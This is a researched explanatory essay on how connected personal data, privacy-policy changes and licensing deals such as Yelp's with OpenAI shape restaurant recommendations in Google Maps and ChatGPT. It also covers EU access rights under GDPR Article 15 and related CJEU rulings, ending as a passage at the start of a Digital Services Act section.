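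The history can outlast the data behind it. Google saves Ask Maps' answers, along with data from connected apps. Suppose Ask Maps reads the booking email and recommends three restaurants near the harbour. If the traveller then disconnects Gmail and deletes the email, the restaurants may remain in the history and show roughly where the hotel is. To remove everything, the traveller has to delete the history as well. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, gives the same warning after describing the five steps for disconnecting the apps.

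Google says that when a user changes or deletes data in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect it. If the traveller deletes the booking, asks again the same evening and gets the same restaurants, the booking may still be influencing the results. Google also notes that when people share a device, one person's searches can end up in another's history.

Google Search has a more convenient comparison. Google says users see a message at the bottom of the results page stating whether the results are personalised, and a "Try without" link that shows the results without personalisation. The link doesn't change the user's settings. It comes close to providing the second list that the traveller needed to check the influence of the hotel booking, but it removes all personalisation at once. If the order changes, the user learns that some personal data mattered but can't tell which. If the order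 stays the same, Google explains that personalisation didn't need to change much. Google describes the link for web searches, not for Maps.

### How a connection for suggestions came to affect ads

Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy said the company didn't show personalised ads based on a user's content in Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October keeps this promise but adds an exception for people who have let another Google service use that content, if that service carries personalised ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) shows the old and new sentences side by side.

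The change matters for place recommendations because they are a main reason to make the data available. Google's policy gives the example of a user who asks Search about a recent hotel booking. Search may use details from the booking email to suggest things to do nearby. Under the new wording, Search may also process some of the data to personalise ads.

In a statement that the anoni.net community quotes from Ars Technica, Google says that connecting apps is optional and that it won't base ads directly on the Gmail inbox or the Photos library. That wording doesn't rule out indirect use. On its help page, Google says that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos, and adds: "That same info may be used to show you ads". Elsewhere on the page, in an answer about training AI models, Google says that when an email is short or particularly relevant, the summary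 may be the email itself. If "summary" means the same thing in both answers, a brief hotel confirmation could reach the ad system more or less whole. Google also says that advertisers get no access to the inbox and that it doesn't personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion.

A close reader could have anticipated the change. While the old promise was still in place, Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Google saved AI answers in Search Services History and also used that history to personalise ads. An answer containing facts from an email might therefore have influenced ads even if the sentence about Gmail stayed the same. Google's spokesperson replied that this was "not the case today". Her reply was more informative than the policy because it described an actual practice, but it came in an email to a journalist and applied only to the day she sent it. Lena Cohen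 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the magazine it was unacceptable that a journalist had to ask before this became known.

The new wording also expanded what some people's existing connections permit. According to a report in The Verge that the anoni.net community cites, people who had connected Gmail or Photos to AI Mode before October may now see ads that reflect their emails or photos. Their settings would look the same as before.

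Even a single page can mislead someone who stops reading early. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* begins with "Your personal data in Google Photos is never used for ads". Further down, under a heading that repeats the word "never", Google adds an exception for people who make their Photos data available to services that support ads.

### Comparing versions of a policy

The surest way to date such changes is to compare versions of the company's own texts. Google keeps an archive of its privacy policy and can display two versions with the differences marked, so reporters could date the advertising exception to the 16 October version rather than the previous one of 1 October. Such a comparison is good evidence of when Google changed its wording but weaker evidence of when it changed its behaviour, because the wording may come months before a feature, as the Gmail permission for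 Maps did, or may describe something the company was already doing.

Few users will make these comparisons themselves, but some websites make them for users. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) covers the version of Google's policy dated 26 May. The site saved a copy the next day and counted eight new sentences, seven deletions and 23 alterations. It also logged the October exception on 17 October, a day after the exception took effect. Sood's article, which Ghedin credits as the first report of the exception, appeared on 23 October.

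The site's summaries need more caution than its saved copies because a language model writes them and, according to ConductAtlas, no person reads them. An earlier summary of the May change began by attributing the policy update to "YouTube Ads". ConductAtlas also withdrew its record of an April change because it had recorded it in reverse.

Even an accurate comparison of two versions of a policy may not show whether the company's practices changed. In May Google added images, files, audio and video to the activity it says it collects. ConductAtlas's first summary concluded that the policy made existing practices more explicit and authorised no new types of collection, but its later summary describes the same addition as an expansion of what Google collects. The policy's wording fits either reading. However, Google wrote in its announcement of the new settings that it "will now save your media"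 to Search Services History, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out new settings for Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, so more than the wording had changed, at least for that history.

ConductAtlas's excerpt from Yelp's privacy policy about signing in through Google or Apple needs similar care. It records a permission in one saved version of the policy, but it doesn't show what Google or Apple sent about a given user, or whether any of that data moved a restaurant up the list. The excerpt may also omit a sentence that limits the permission, just as the opening lines of the Google Photos page omit the exception for ads. Anyone relying on it should find the full policy that was in force on the date in question.

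## How commercial agreements change the data behind results

Google says it licenses some of the business information in Maps from other companies. Such contracts determine whose reviews, photos and opening hours an app may use, so a traveller's list of restaurants can change when a company gains or loses a supplier, even if the traveller's own data and settings stay the same. Most announced deals cover data about places. Agreements to transfer personal data are harder to find, and they raise the separate question of who learns about the traveller.

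### Yelp's licence to OpenAI

Yelp's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), dated 12 February, mentioned a recently signed agreement with OpenAI but gave no terms. Axios published the main terms on 23 July in *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews*. Yelp licenses its reviews, ratings, photos and other business details to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT's answers. Yelp's name and links appear when OpenAI uses the content, but OpenAI controls how they look. Yelp can make similar deals with other AI companies. Neither company would disclose the price.

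Yelp's *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), dated 6 August, said the company's ratings and reviews "recently began powering" ChatGPT's local results "in relevant categories", but didn't name the date or the categories. A traveller who asked ChatGPT about restaurants in late July therefore can't tell whether Yelp's reviews affected the answer. PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) reported on 10 August that users could also reserve a table or join a waiting list through Yelp without leaving the chat. By November they could also ask plumbers and other tradespeople for quotes.

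Yelp's accounts provide only a rough estimate of what OpenAI pays for its data. The company reports data licensing under "other revenue", along with food ordering and Hatch, an AI customer-communications business it bought in February. Other revenue rose from $16.7 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $33.0 million a year later. In June, Hatch's revenue was running at about $35 million a year, or nearly $9 million a quarter. That leaves an increase of $7 million to $8 million for food ordering and data licensing to all customers combined. OpenAI's payments for that quarter were probably no higher than this, though the contract may set larger payments for later.

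It is also unclear which reviews OpenAI receives. Yelp's software sets some reviews aside as "not recommended", and these don't count towards a business's star rating. Rollison (2026) states in *Why Yelp AI Search Citations Are Reshaping Local Visibility* that only recommended reviews go to other platforms, but the marketing agency WebFX notes that neither Yelp nor OpenAI has said whether the licensed data includes the filtered ones. The filtered reviews make up about a quarter of all Yelp reviews, so a language model given them might describe a restaurant differently from its Yelp page.

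Some of Yelp's other deals are even less visible. In February the company credited part of its growth to agreements with "major AI search providers", but named only OpenAI. *Yelp Stock Rises Nearly 3%* (International Business Times, 2026) and *Yelp Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) report that Stoppelman, the chief executive, named Meta as a second partner in November. Neither report gives any terms or identifies the Meta products that use the data. Yelp disclosed the partnership to investors on an earnings call, which few people who ask Meta's assistant for a restaurant are likely to follow.

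### One supplier, many apps

Yelp has sold its data in this way for years. Axios compares the OpenAI deal to Yelp's earlier deals with Apple Maps and Amazon's Alexa, and also names Yahoo+ as a customer. Rollison, who writes for the marketing software company SOCi, adds Bing, DuckDuckGo, the delivery app DoorDash, the AI search engine Perplexity and car navigation systems.

When the same restaurant appears near the top in Apple Maps, Bing and ChatGPT, all three results may depend partly on the same Yelp reviews, though a traveller might take them for separate recommendations. Mistakes spread in the same way. Rollison warns that a single outdated Yelp listing can reach Apple Maps, Bing and DoorDash.

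A company's choice of data supplier may have little to do with the quality of the data. In February 2014, Yahoo announced that it would add Yelp's listings and reviews to its search results, and Microsoft announced that it would use Foursquare's location data in Bing and on Windows phones. Fortune reported that the Yahoo deal was a surprise because the press had been predicting a partnership with Foursquare for months. A person familiar with Foursquare told the magazine that the company had rejected a deal because Yahoo didn't also want to invest in it. Microsoft did invest, and its deal wasn't exclusive, so Foursquare could have supplied both. If that account is right, Yahoo users saw Yelp's reviews partly because Yahoo and Foursquare disagreed about an investment.

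Foursquare built its place data partly from people's movements. By 2014 its users had made 5 billion check-ins, and it had collected more data from some 50,000 partners, including Instagram, that used its location database.

A supplier's content can keep affecting results after its licence ends, so even a user who knows the end date can't rule it out. Yelp once licensed content to Google, but the relationship broke down into years of conflict, and Yelp is now suing Google for allegedly favouring its own local results. According to Rollison, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, still cite Yelp more than any other third party in local answers, presumably because Google can find and link to Yelp's public pages.

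### What ChatGPT's traffic contained in Dubai

Outsiders can sometimes find signs of a supplier in the data that an assistant sends to a user's browser. Suganthan, a search specialist, captured such data from a paid account in Dubai on 4 July 2026, nearly three weeks before Axios reported the Yelp terms, and describes it in *Yelp is licensing its reviews to ChatGPT*.

Suganthan asked ChatGPT which nearby pharmacies were open. ChatGPT returned 28 businesses, each with details including its rating, number of reviews, location, distance, whether it was open, and its Google Place ID, the code that Google assigns to a place in its database. Two fields whose names suggest ranking, "rank" and "ranking_score", were empty in this query and in a second one that produced a map, so ChatGPT must order the businesses somewhere that isn't visible in the browser's traffic. A field for review highlights was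 also empty, and Suganthan expected Yelp's review text to start filling it once the licence took effect.

Suganthan concluded that the local data was "all Google". The identifiers are good evidence that ChatGPT's records matched entries in Google's database, but they don't prove every rating and opening time came from there, because a company can use one supplier's identifiers to link records from several others. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) offers earlier evidence of a link with Google, quoting a marketer who changed a web address in a Google business profile and immediately saw it change in ChatGPT.

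Rollison argues that OpenAI can't license Google's local data because the two companies compete. The Dubai records carried the supplier labels "b1" and "serp", the second a common abbreviation for "search engine results page". OpenAI might instead have bought the data from a firm that copies Google's results, but the labels alone don't prove that.

The capture covers one account in one city, with one local query and one map query. Suganthan notes that few people in Dubai use Yelp, so a capture there might contain no Yelp data even after the licence took effect. The results also depended on wording, since "near me" triggered ChatGPT's local system while a request for coffee "in Dubai" produced an ordinary web search with a map on top.

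### Tests from August 2026

On 4 August, WebFX ran ten ChatGPT queries about San Francisco without logging in, five for restaurants and five for home services. For the restaurant queries, ChatGPT cited sources such as Eater SF, The Infatuation, OpenTable and Reddit. It didn't cite Yelp for any of the ten, although two days later Yelp told its shareholders that ChatGPT was already using its data. WebFX cautions that a missing citation doesn't prove that Yelp's data is missing, since OpenAI decides how to present it.

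The marketing agency Steady Demand (2026) got a very different result in the same month. It tested 2,880 prompts across 12 metropolitan areas and 12 types of business, and found Yelp attached to ChatGPT's structured business cards in 95.83% of runs. Both findings can be correct, because WebFX counted the sources cited in answers, while Steady Demand looked at cards about individual businesses. OpenAI may also have expanded its use of Yelp's data during August, or shown different versions to people who weren't logged in.

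Steady Demand designed its test to check a claim that most of ChatGPT's local results came from Foursquare's city guide. Foursquare says its data on more than 100 million places powers ChatGPT search, and Steady Demand accepts that the partnership is real. But ChatGPT's main version never cited Foursquare, and a second version cited it once in 1,728 runs. A supplier may be able to provide data behind an assistant's answers without being cited, but the citations would look the same if OpenAI hardly used Foursquare's data for these questions.

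A Yelp link does not prove that an answer used the licensed data, because an assistant can find a public Yelp page through an ordinary web search without a licence. An early study, BrightLocal's *Uncovering ChatGPT Search Sources*, found no Yelp pages among the directories that ChatGPT used. But research that Yelp commissioned counted about 512,700 citations of its pages by ChatGPT and three other AI services in the last quarter of 2025, before Yelp announced the OpenAI agreement. To detect the contract's effect, a researcher would need to send the same questions from the same accounts before and after the change, in a city where people use Yelp.

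### Agreements that move personal data

The Yelp terms that Axios reported cover data about places, but such agreements can also send personal data to the supplier, because an app may have to tell the supplier what the user wants. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries and sends them to outside search providers. If the user has memory turned on and has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

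The search provider in this example receives a dietary preference and a city. According to OpenAI, it doesn't receive the user's account information or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The provider then returns vegan restaurants without knowing whose preference it used. Personal data has changed the list the traveller sees, but any sources shown beside it name only the websites.

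OpenAI also estimates a user's general location from the IP address, which may explain how ChatGPT knew Suganthan's neighbourhood although the browser had sent only a time zone. OpenAI may share location with outside providers of business listings, which it calls "trusted" but doesn't name. It lists OpenTable, Resy and Yelp as its booking partners. When a user books, ChatGPT may ask permission to pass on their name and email address. If a Yelp reservation requires a credit card, the user completes it with OpenTable, so the booking also involves a company not named beside the table.

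The search engine DuckDuckGo is more specific about some of its suppliers, naming Yelp as a source of local business ads and Apple as a source of maps. It says it passes all requests to partners through its own servers so that they can't link a search to a person. This protection ends when the user leaves DuckDuckGo. Someone who clicks on a Yelp ad to order food, for example, usually lands on Yelp's site, where Yelp's privacy policy applies. These are DuckDuckGo's own statements about its systems, but they show that a company can name a supplier and describe what the supplier learns without publishing the contract.

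Personal data can also leave an app without a specially negotiated deal. Developers often build in tracking code, which is software from another company that reports what people do in the app. In early 2019, the campaign group Privacy International found that Yelp, the language app Duolingo and the job search app Indeed were sending personal data to Facebook. Android Authority's *Yelp, Duolingo, other apps send personal data to Facebook without consent* (published around that time, though a repost misdates it to 2025) explains that some developers send the data to analyse it with Facebook's tools. Leaving Facebook didn't necessarily stop apps from sending it a person's data. Facebook said app developers were responsible for collecting the data lawfully.

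Privacy International's 2019 test found that Yelp's app sent data to Facebook. It didn't show that Facebook sent anything back, or that the transfer changed which restaurants Yelp recommended. The app may send different data now, since the developer can add or remove tracking code in any update. Users worried about privacy have reason to care about the transfer either way, but only data that reaches the recommender can influence its results.

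### Mistaking a new supplier for a new preference

A change in place data can mislead users who are trying to work out how their personal data affects their results. In an invented example, a traveller's assistant ranks a noodle bar above a bistro in June because its data supplier rates the noodle bar 4.6 and the bistro 4.4. In July the traveller deletes a saved note about liking noodles. In August the assistant switches to a supplier that rates the noodle bar 4.1 and the bistro 4.5, and the bistro moves to the top. The traveller will probably think that deleting the note changed the ranking, although the new ratings alone would have been enough.

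Checking the date of the switch might correct the mistake, but suppliers and their customers rarely publish it. Yelp says its data reached ChatGPT "recently" and for "relevant categories", which doesn't establish when the change happened or whether it affected a question about noodles. Comparing several apps doesn't help much either. Yelp's deals aren't exclusive, so a change in its data could alter the results in all of them at once. An app with several suppliers could also change its results even if nothing changed at Yelp.

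Suppliers can also vary from one request to the next. Researchers have found labels in ChatGPT's traffic that seem to identify the services fetching its web results. For *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Green sent 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and recorded 9,946 completed searches. For 88.4% of prompts, the main source was the same every time, usually one labelled "labrador". It changed for the other 11.6%. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that when the source changed, so did the websites ChatGPT cited, and that users can't see the labels in the citations.

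Two people can get the same page through different services. Suganthan, in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, asked about a lawn mower review that another researcher had received under the label "bing", and in the same week received the same page labelled "bright". Across 30 of Suganthan's conversations, 558 results were labelled "bright", 21 "labrador" and none "bing". Green's searches had mostly come through "labrador", so the mix may depend on the account, the questions or both. These tests covered web searches in general, but the services that supply restaurant data may vary less.

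People who can read ChatGPT's traffic still can't see the commercial agreements behind it. The labels "bright" and "oxylabs" in that traffic point to Bright Data and Oxylabs, two rival firms that collect web pages for customers. But Suganthan, in *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, doesn't claim that OpenAI pays them, because no contract appears in the data.

### What a supplier's name tells the user

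Yelp and OpenAI could reply that users don't need the contract, because Yelp's name and links appear wherever ChatGPT uses its content. This attribution is useful because a traveller who sees a 4.5 rating with Yelp's name beside it can open the page, read the reviews and decide whether to trust them. It is also in demand: in a Morning Consult survey, 72% of respondents thought AI platforms should always identify their sources, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT gains access to Yelp reviews, ratings, and photos*.

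Steady Demand's figure of 95.83% suggests that ChatGPT attaches Yelp's name to its business cards most of the time. But OpenAI controls the design and can make the name less prominent, and it sometimes controls the wording too. Under OpenAI's *Local services Get Quote conversion spec*, which covers partner companies that offer quotes from tradespeople in ChatGPT, the button always reads "Get Quote", even if the partner supplies a different label. The user may learn who the partner is when its form opens, but only after choosing a business.

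The same document illustrates a larger weakness, which is that a partner's data could affect results before any partner's name appears on the screen. Partners send OpenAI lists of businesses with names, addresses and coordinates, and ChatGPT indexes these records for search, so a partner's list could help determine which plumbers ChatGPT finds. Similarly, a Yelp label identifies the source of a rating or photo, but not the data that put one restaurant above another. For example, Yelp's stars might appear beside a restaurant that ChatGPT found through Foursquare and ranked by its distance from the hotel.

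The label also doesn't cover the traveller's own data. In OpenAI's example, the word "vegan" came from a saved memory and entered the query before any supplier returned a restaurant. A technically skilled user might discover this by inspecting the browser's traffic, but the format of that traffic can change. Suganthan found that a field containing ChatGPT's rewritten queries had disappeared, though the searches were still readable in a new format. Someone who reads only the answer could see Yelp's name beside every restaurant without knowing that ChatGPT had searched for vegan food.

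## What people get when they request their own data

A user who suspects that ChatGPT added the word "vegan" to a restaurant search can ask OpenAI for the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union, this right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company normally has a month to answer and can't charge for a first copy. Many apps also have a download button, which is faster but may leave out data the user is entitled to receive.

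A full reply can show what the company knew about the user, and sometimes where it got the information. It is much less likely to show whether that information moved a restaurant up the list. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only for certain automated decisions, which probably don't include restaurant recommendations.

### What Article 15 covers

A person can ask a company whether it processes their personal data. If it does, the company must give them a copy and tell them why it processes the data, which categories of data it holds, how long it expects to keep them and who receives them. It must also tell them about their rights to correct or delete the data, to object to its use and to complain to a regulator. For some automated decisions, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

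If the company didn't collect the data from the person, that person also has a right to "any available information as to their source". This is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to provenance. For example, if a traveller signed in to Yelp through Google and Google passed on some of their details, Yelp should be able to identify Google as the source.

This right covers only "available" information, so a company that has lost track of where a record came from, as Facebook's engineers feared in 2021, may have nothing to report. The right also works poorly for data that moves within one company. When a hotel emails a booking confirmation to a Gmail user and Ask Maps later reads it, Google could arguably name the hotel as the source without mentioning that the booking reached Maps through Gmail.

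The California Consumer Privacy Act lets California residents ask a business for the specific pieces of personal information it has collected about them and the categories of sources. A category can be as broad as "social networks" or "data brokers", so a Californian might learn only that Yelp had received data from "platforms", while a European could ask whether that meant Google or Apple. The Californian right is wider than the European one in one respect, because it isn't limited to data that came from someone else. The Act's definition of personal information also expressly includes inferences about a person's preferences.

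### Who received the data

Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient", which left it unclear whether a company could give only the categories. In January 2019 an Austrian known in court papers as RW asked Österreichische Post, the country's postal company, who had received his data. The company, which also published telephone directories, replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. After he sued, it listed types of recipient, including advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. Two Austrian courts considered this list sufficient.

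The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, disagreed. It ruled in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023) that a company must name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks. The company may give only categories of recipients if it can't identify them, for instance because it hasn't chosen them yet, or if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

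The ruling could help users of AI assistants. If OpenAI sent a European user's location to one of its unnamed providers of business listings, the user could ask which company received it, provided the information was still personal data when sent. A search for vegan restaurants in Lisbon with no account details attached might not count as personal data.

RW's case was about companies that receive data. The judges reasoned that people need those companies' names to exercise their other rights, such as getting data corrected or deleted. The same reasoning would support naming companies that supply data, but the Court didn't have to decide that.

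### What counts as a copy

Four months later, the CJEU decided *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023). A man had asked CRIF, a firm that assesses people's creditworthiness, for his data and for the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary, and the Austrian data protection authority accepted this. The Court ruled that a copy must be a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the person's data, so a general description isn't enough. The company must also provide extracts or whole documents if the person can't exercise their rights without them.

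The judges interpreted "personal data" to include what a company infers about someone, such as their ability to pay. By that standard, "prefers high-end dining establishments" is the traveller's personal data even though software generated it. A download with only searches and reviews is therefore incomplete if the company also stores inferred tastes.

The Court added that when a company generates data from other data, the person may need to see the context to understand it. A traveller who received their user embedding could argue that a list of numbers isn't intelligible and that the company has to explain it, although the judgment doesn't deal with embeddings.

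The Austrian court had also asked about metadata, and the CJEU answered that the right to an electronic copy covers only the personal data itself. An assistant's log might record that it opened the traveller's inbox at 7.04 pm. The traveller can get that entry only if it counts as personal data, which it probably does because it records something about an identifiable person. The entry would show when the assistant opened the inbox, which no settings page can show.

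### The right to an explanation

An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had run an automated assessment and found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. It declined to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

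In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain which of her data it used in a way she can understand, even if the system is complex. It doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm, and the court thought that a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

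They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is very close to the definition of influence used for recommendations. A restaurant app might tell the traveller, for example, that the Thai restaurant would have ranked sixth without the hotel booking.

If the booking and the location history overlap, the app would have to test the two together to give a useful answer. The Court referred to "a variation in the personal data", which is broad enough to allow that but doesn't require it.

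The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as a record of a colleague's dinner that influenced a recommendation. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

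### Whether a restaurant list is serious enough

CK's right to an explanation depended on the kind of decision she faced. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

A personalised restaurant list meets part of this description. No person reviews it before it appears, and the software evaluates the user's preferences, location and movements, which are all in the GDPR's definition of profiling. But the user still chooses where to eat, can scroll further down or use another app, and loses little if the second-best restaurant comes first. On any ordinary reading, the effect isn't comparable to being refused a loan or a job.

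Some related decisions are more serious. If a booking service automatically refused a guest a room because of a risk score, the case would look much more like CK's. A restaurant's owner may also have more at stake than its customers, since the owner could lose their income if the restaurant dropped off the list. But the ranking evaluates the restaurant, and it is doubtful that this counts as a decision based on the owner's personal data.

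A user could still argue for a wider right. Article 15 requires companies to explain the logic of automated decisions "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, so the duty could extend to other cases. The GDPR's introductory text also refers to people's right to know the logic of "any automatic personal data processing". However, the CJEU limited its 2025 ruling to decisions under Article 22, and introductory text doesn't create duties by itself. A traveller can ask a company to explain a restaurant list, but the company would have the better argument for refusing.

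In the 2025 judgment, the judges also restated that data a company generates itself falls under the GDPR's rules for data not obtained from the person. The right to learn where data came from should therefore arguably cover inferred data too, even when the decision based on it is minor. A traveller who found "likes Sichuan food" in their profile could then ask what the company based that on. The Court hasn't ruled on such a request.

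### What requests have produced

In all three court cases, the company replied to the request, but the person didn't get what they had asked for. Österreichische Post described its partners in general terms, and RW waited four years for a ruling that he was entitled to their names. CRIF sent a summary, and Dun & Bradstreet sent a score that didn't match the refusal. These cases can't show how often map or review companies reply, or how often they name a source, because people go to court only over bad answers. A response rate would be a poor measure of success, since all three companies would count as having responded.

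Data requests can also be useful. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) mentions Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights as workers. Researchers also ask volunteers to request their own data and donate it.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used this method to study the notes ChatGPT keeps about its users, known as memories. They analysed data from 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. To qualify, people needed to have used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. About a third were in the United States and most of the others were in Europe. The researchers found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the participants.

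Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently. The difference is so large that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

| What the memories contained | Share of memories |
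|---|---|
| Psychological information, such as desires, beliefs or emotions | 52% |
| Personal data, as the researchers applied the GDPR's definition | 28% |
| Especially sensitive data, such as information about health | 7% |

A language model sorted the memories into these categories. For the two legal categories, the researchers checked 100 memories by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time on average, so the percentages are approximate. The 28% is also probably too low as a legal estimate, because the CJEU counts opinions and assessments as personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. By that standard, almost any note about a user's tastes would qualify, including "is vegan".

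Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. The rest matter for recommendations because a user might not recognise them. For example, ChatGPT could record that a user is vegan after they ask for vegan restaurants on behalf of a friend.

The data also let the researchers trace each ChatGPT memory back to the message that had prompted it, a link that an ordinary list of memories might not show. A user with the same file could find out, for example, that "is vegan" came from a conversation in March. But this record doesn't show which later answers used the memory. To find out whether it changed a list of restaurants, the user would have to look at the search ChatGPT ran, or delete the memory and ask again.

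This study covers one assistant and 80 volunteers who used it regularly and were willing to share their conversations. Its findings also depend on what OpenAI chose to include in the file and how it stored memories at the time. The study is good evidence that a data request can reveal notes a user never asked for, but it doesn't show that Google Maps or Yelp would provide as much detail.

### What a download would show about last night's list

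Suppose the traveller used Ask Maps last night to find dinner near the hotel, and a Thai restaurant came second in the results. This morning they download their account history and also send Google a full request under Article 15. The table shows what each could reveal if Google answers properly.

| Question about the list | Account history | Full reply under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company hold the hotel booking? | Yes, if it includes the inbox | Yes |
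| Did Ask Maps use the booking? | Possibly, if the saved answer mentions the hotel | Possibly, if the company logged it |
| Has the company inferred a taste for Thai food? | Only if the download includes inferred data | Yes, if the company stores it |
| Which other companies supplied personal data? | Only if it labels the source | Yes, if the company still knows |
| Who supplied the restaurant's rating? | No | No, because the rating isn't the traveller's personal data |
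| Why did the restaurant come second? | No | Probably not |

Google saves Ask Maps' answers, so the traveller could probably recover the list itself. If an answer named the hotel when the traveller hadn't, that would be a strong sign that Ask Maps had found the name in their data. But the name might have come from the location history rather than the email.

Dates can rule out some data as an influence. If the traveller photographed a curry after receiving the list, the photo can't have influenced it. A search from last week could have, but its presence in the history shows only that it was available. A search missing from the history may also have had an influence, because a profile can retain a habit after the user deletes the records it was inferred from.

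Some of the most relevant data may no longer exist when the traveller requests it, because a company has little reason to keep the score of every restaurant it considered. The profile may also have changed since the list was produced, so even a complete copy could differ from the version that produced it.

For these reasons the traveller would learn more from specific questions than from a general request for "all my data". They could ask for every inferred food preference and its source, any log of the data Ask Maps fetched at the time of the query, and the names of companies that received the query. If the company answered that it keeps no such log, the traveller would learn that the company itself could no longer check which data Ask Maps had used.

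### Proposed limits on access requests

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies can already charge for a request or refuse it if they can show it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the proposal would let them do the same when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies would still have to prove their case, but only to a "reasonable level" when they claim a request is excessive. The practical effect is speculative, according to the commentary.

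Supporters of the package say it would make European companies more competitive. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029, though that figure is for the whole package, which also changes the rules on cookies and AI. An Irish minister quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". There is a reasonable case for some limit on access requests, because answering one can take staff many hours and some people may send them mainly to put pressure on a company in an unrelated dispute.

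EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, objects that the GDPR already protects companies against such requests. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that the new wording would let companies judge people's motives and refuse their requests without clear criteria. EDRi argues that access requests are often the only practical way to uncover discriminatory profiling or other misuse of data, and that large companies would benefit more from the change than small ones. If lawmakers do add limits, it wants companies to give specific reasons for each refusal within a short, fixed time.

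The dispute over motives matters for the evidence in this section. The participants in the ChatGPT study requested their data to give it to researchers, and the Uber drivers wanted to defend their rights at work. A company could argue that neither purpose was "the protection of their data". A traveller who wants to know whether an app read their email would have a stronger case, because the CJEU has repeatedly said that one purpose of the right is to let people check how a company uses their data. But the traveller might have to persuade the company of this purpose before seeing anything.

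The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, which now prohibits automated decisions with some exceptions, to allow them under certain conditions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change early in the negotiations, along with a narrower definition of personal data. In June, a group of countries led by Germany and Poland blocked the Council's text. In July, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) still listed weaker access rights among the package's dangers.

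The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl expected the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, but doesn't mention access requests.

Members of Parliament have proposed many changes of their own. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal's parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split in the centre-right EPP, its largest political group. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until a new law takes effect, companies must answer access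 requests under the existing rules.

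## Platform transparency rules and what compliance audits found

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems to everyone, whereas an access request gives one person a copy of their own data. The largest platforms must also pay an outside auditor to check each year whether they comply. A companion law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), lets users stop some companies from sharing personal data between their services. An app can meet all these duties without telling a traveller why a Thai restaurant came second. But the audits, unlike a privacy policy, provide the judgement of someone outside the company who has examined the system.

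### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's duties depend on a service's type and size. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, describe an online platform as a service that stores information that users provide and makes it public, such as social media or an online marketplace. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the duties specific to platforms. The strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the European Commission placed Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping and YouTube in this group in April 2023.

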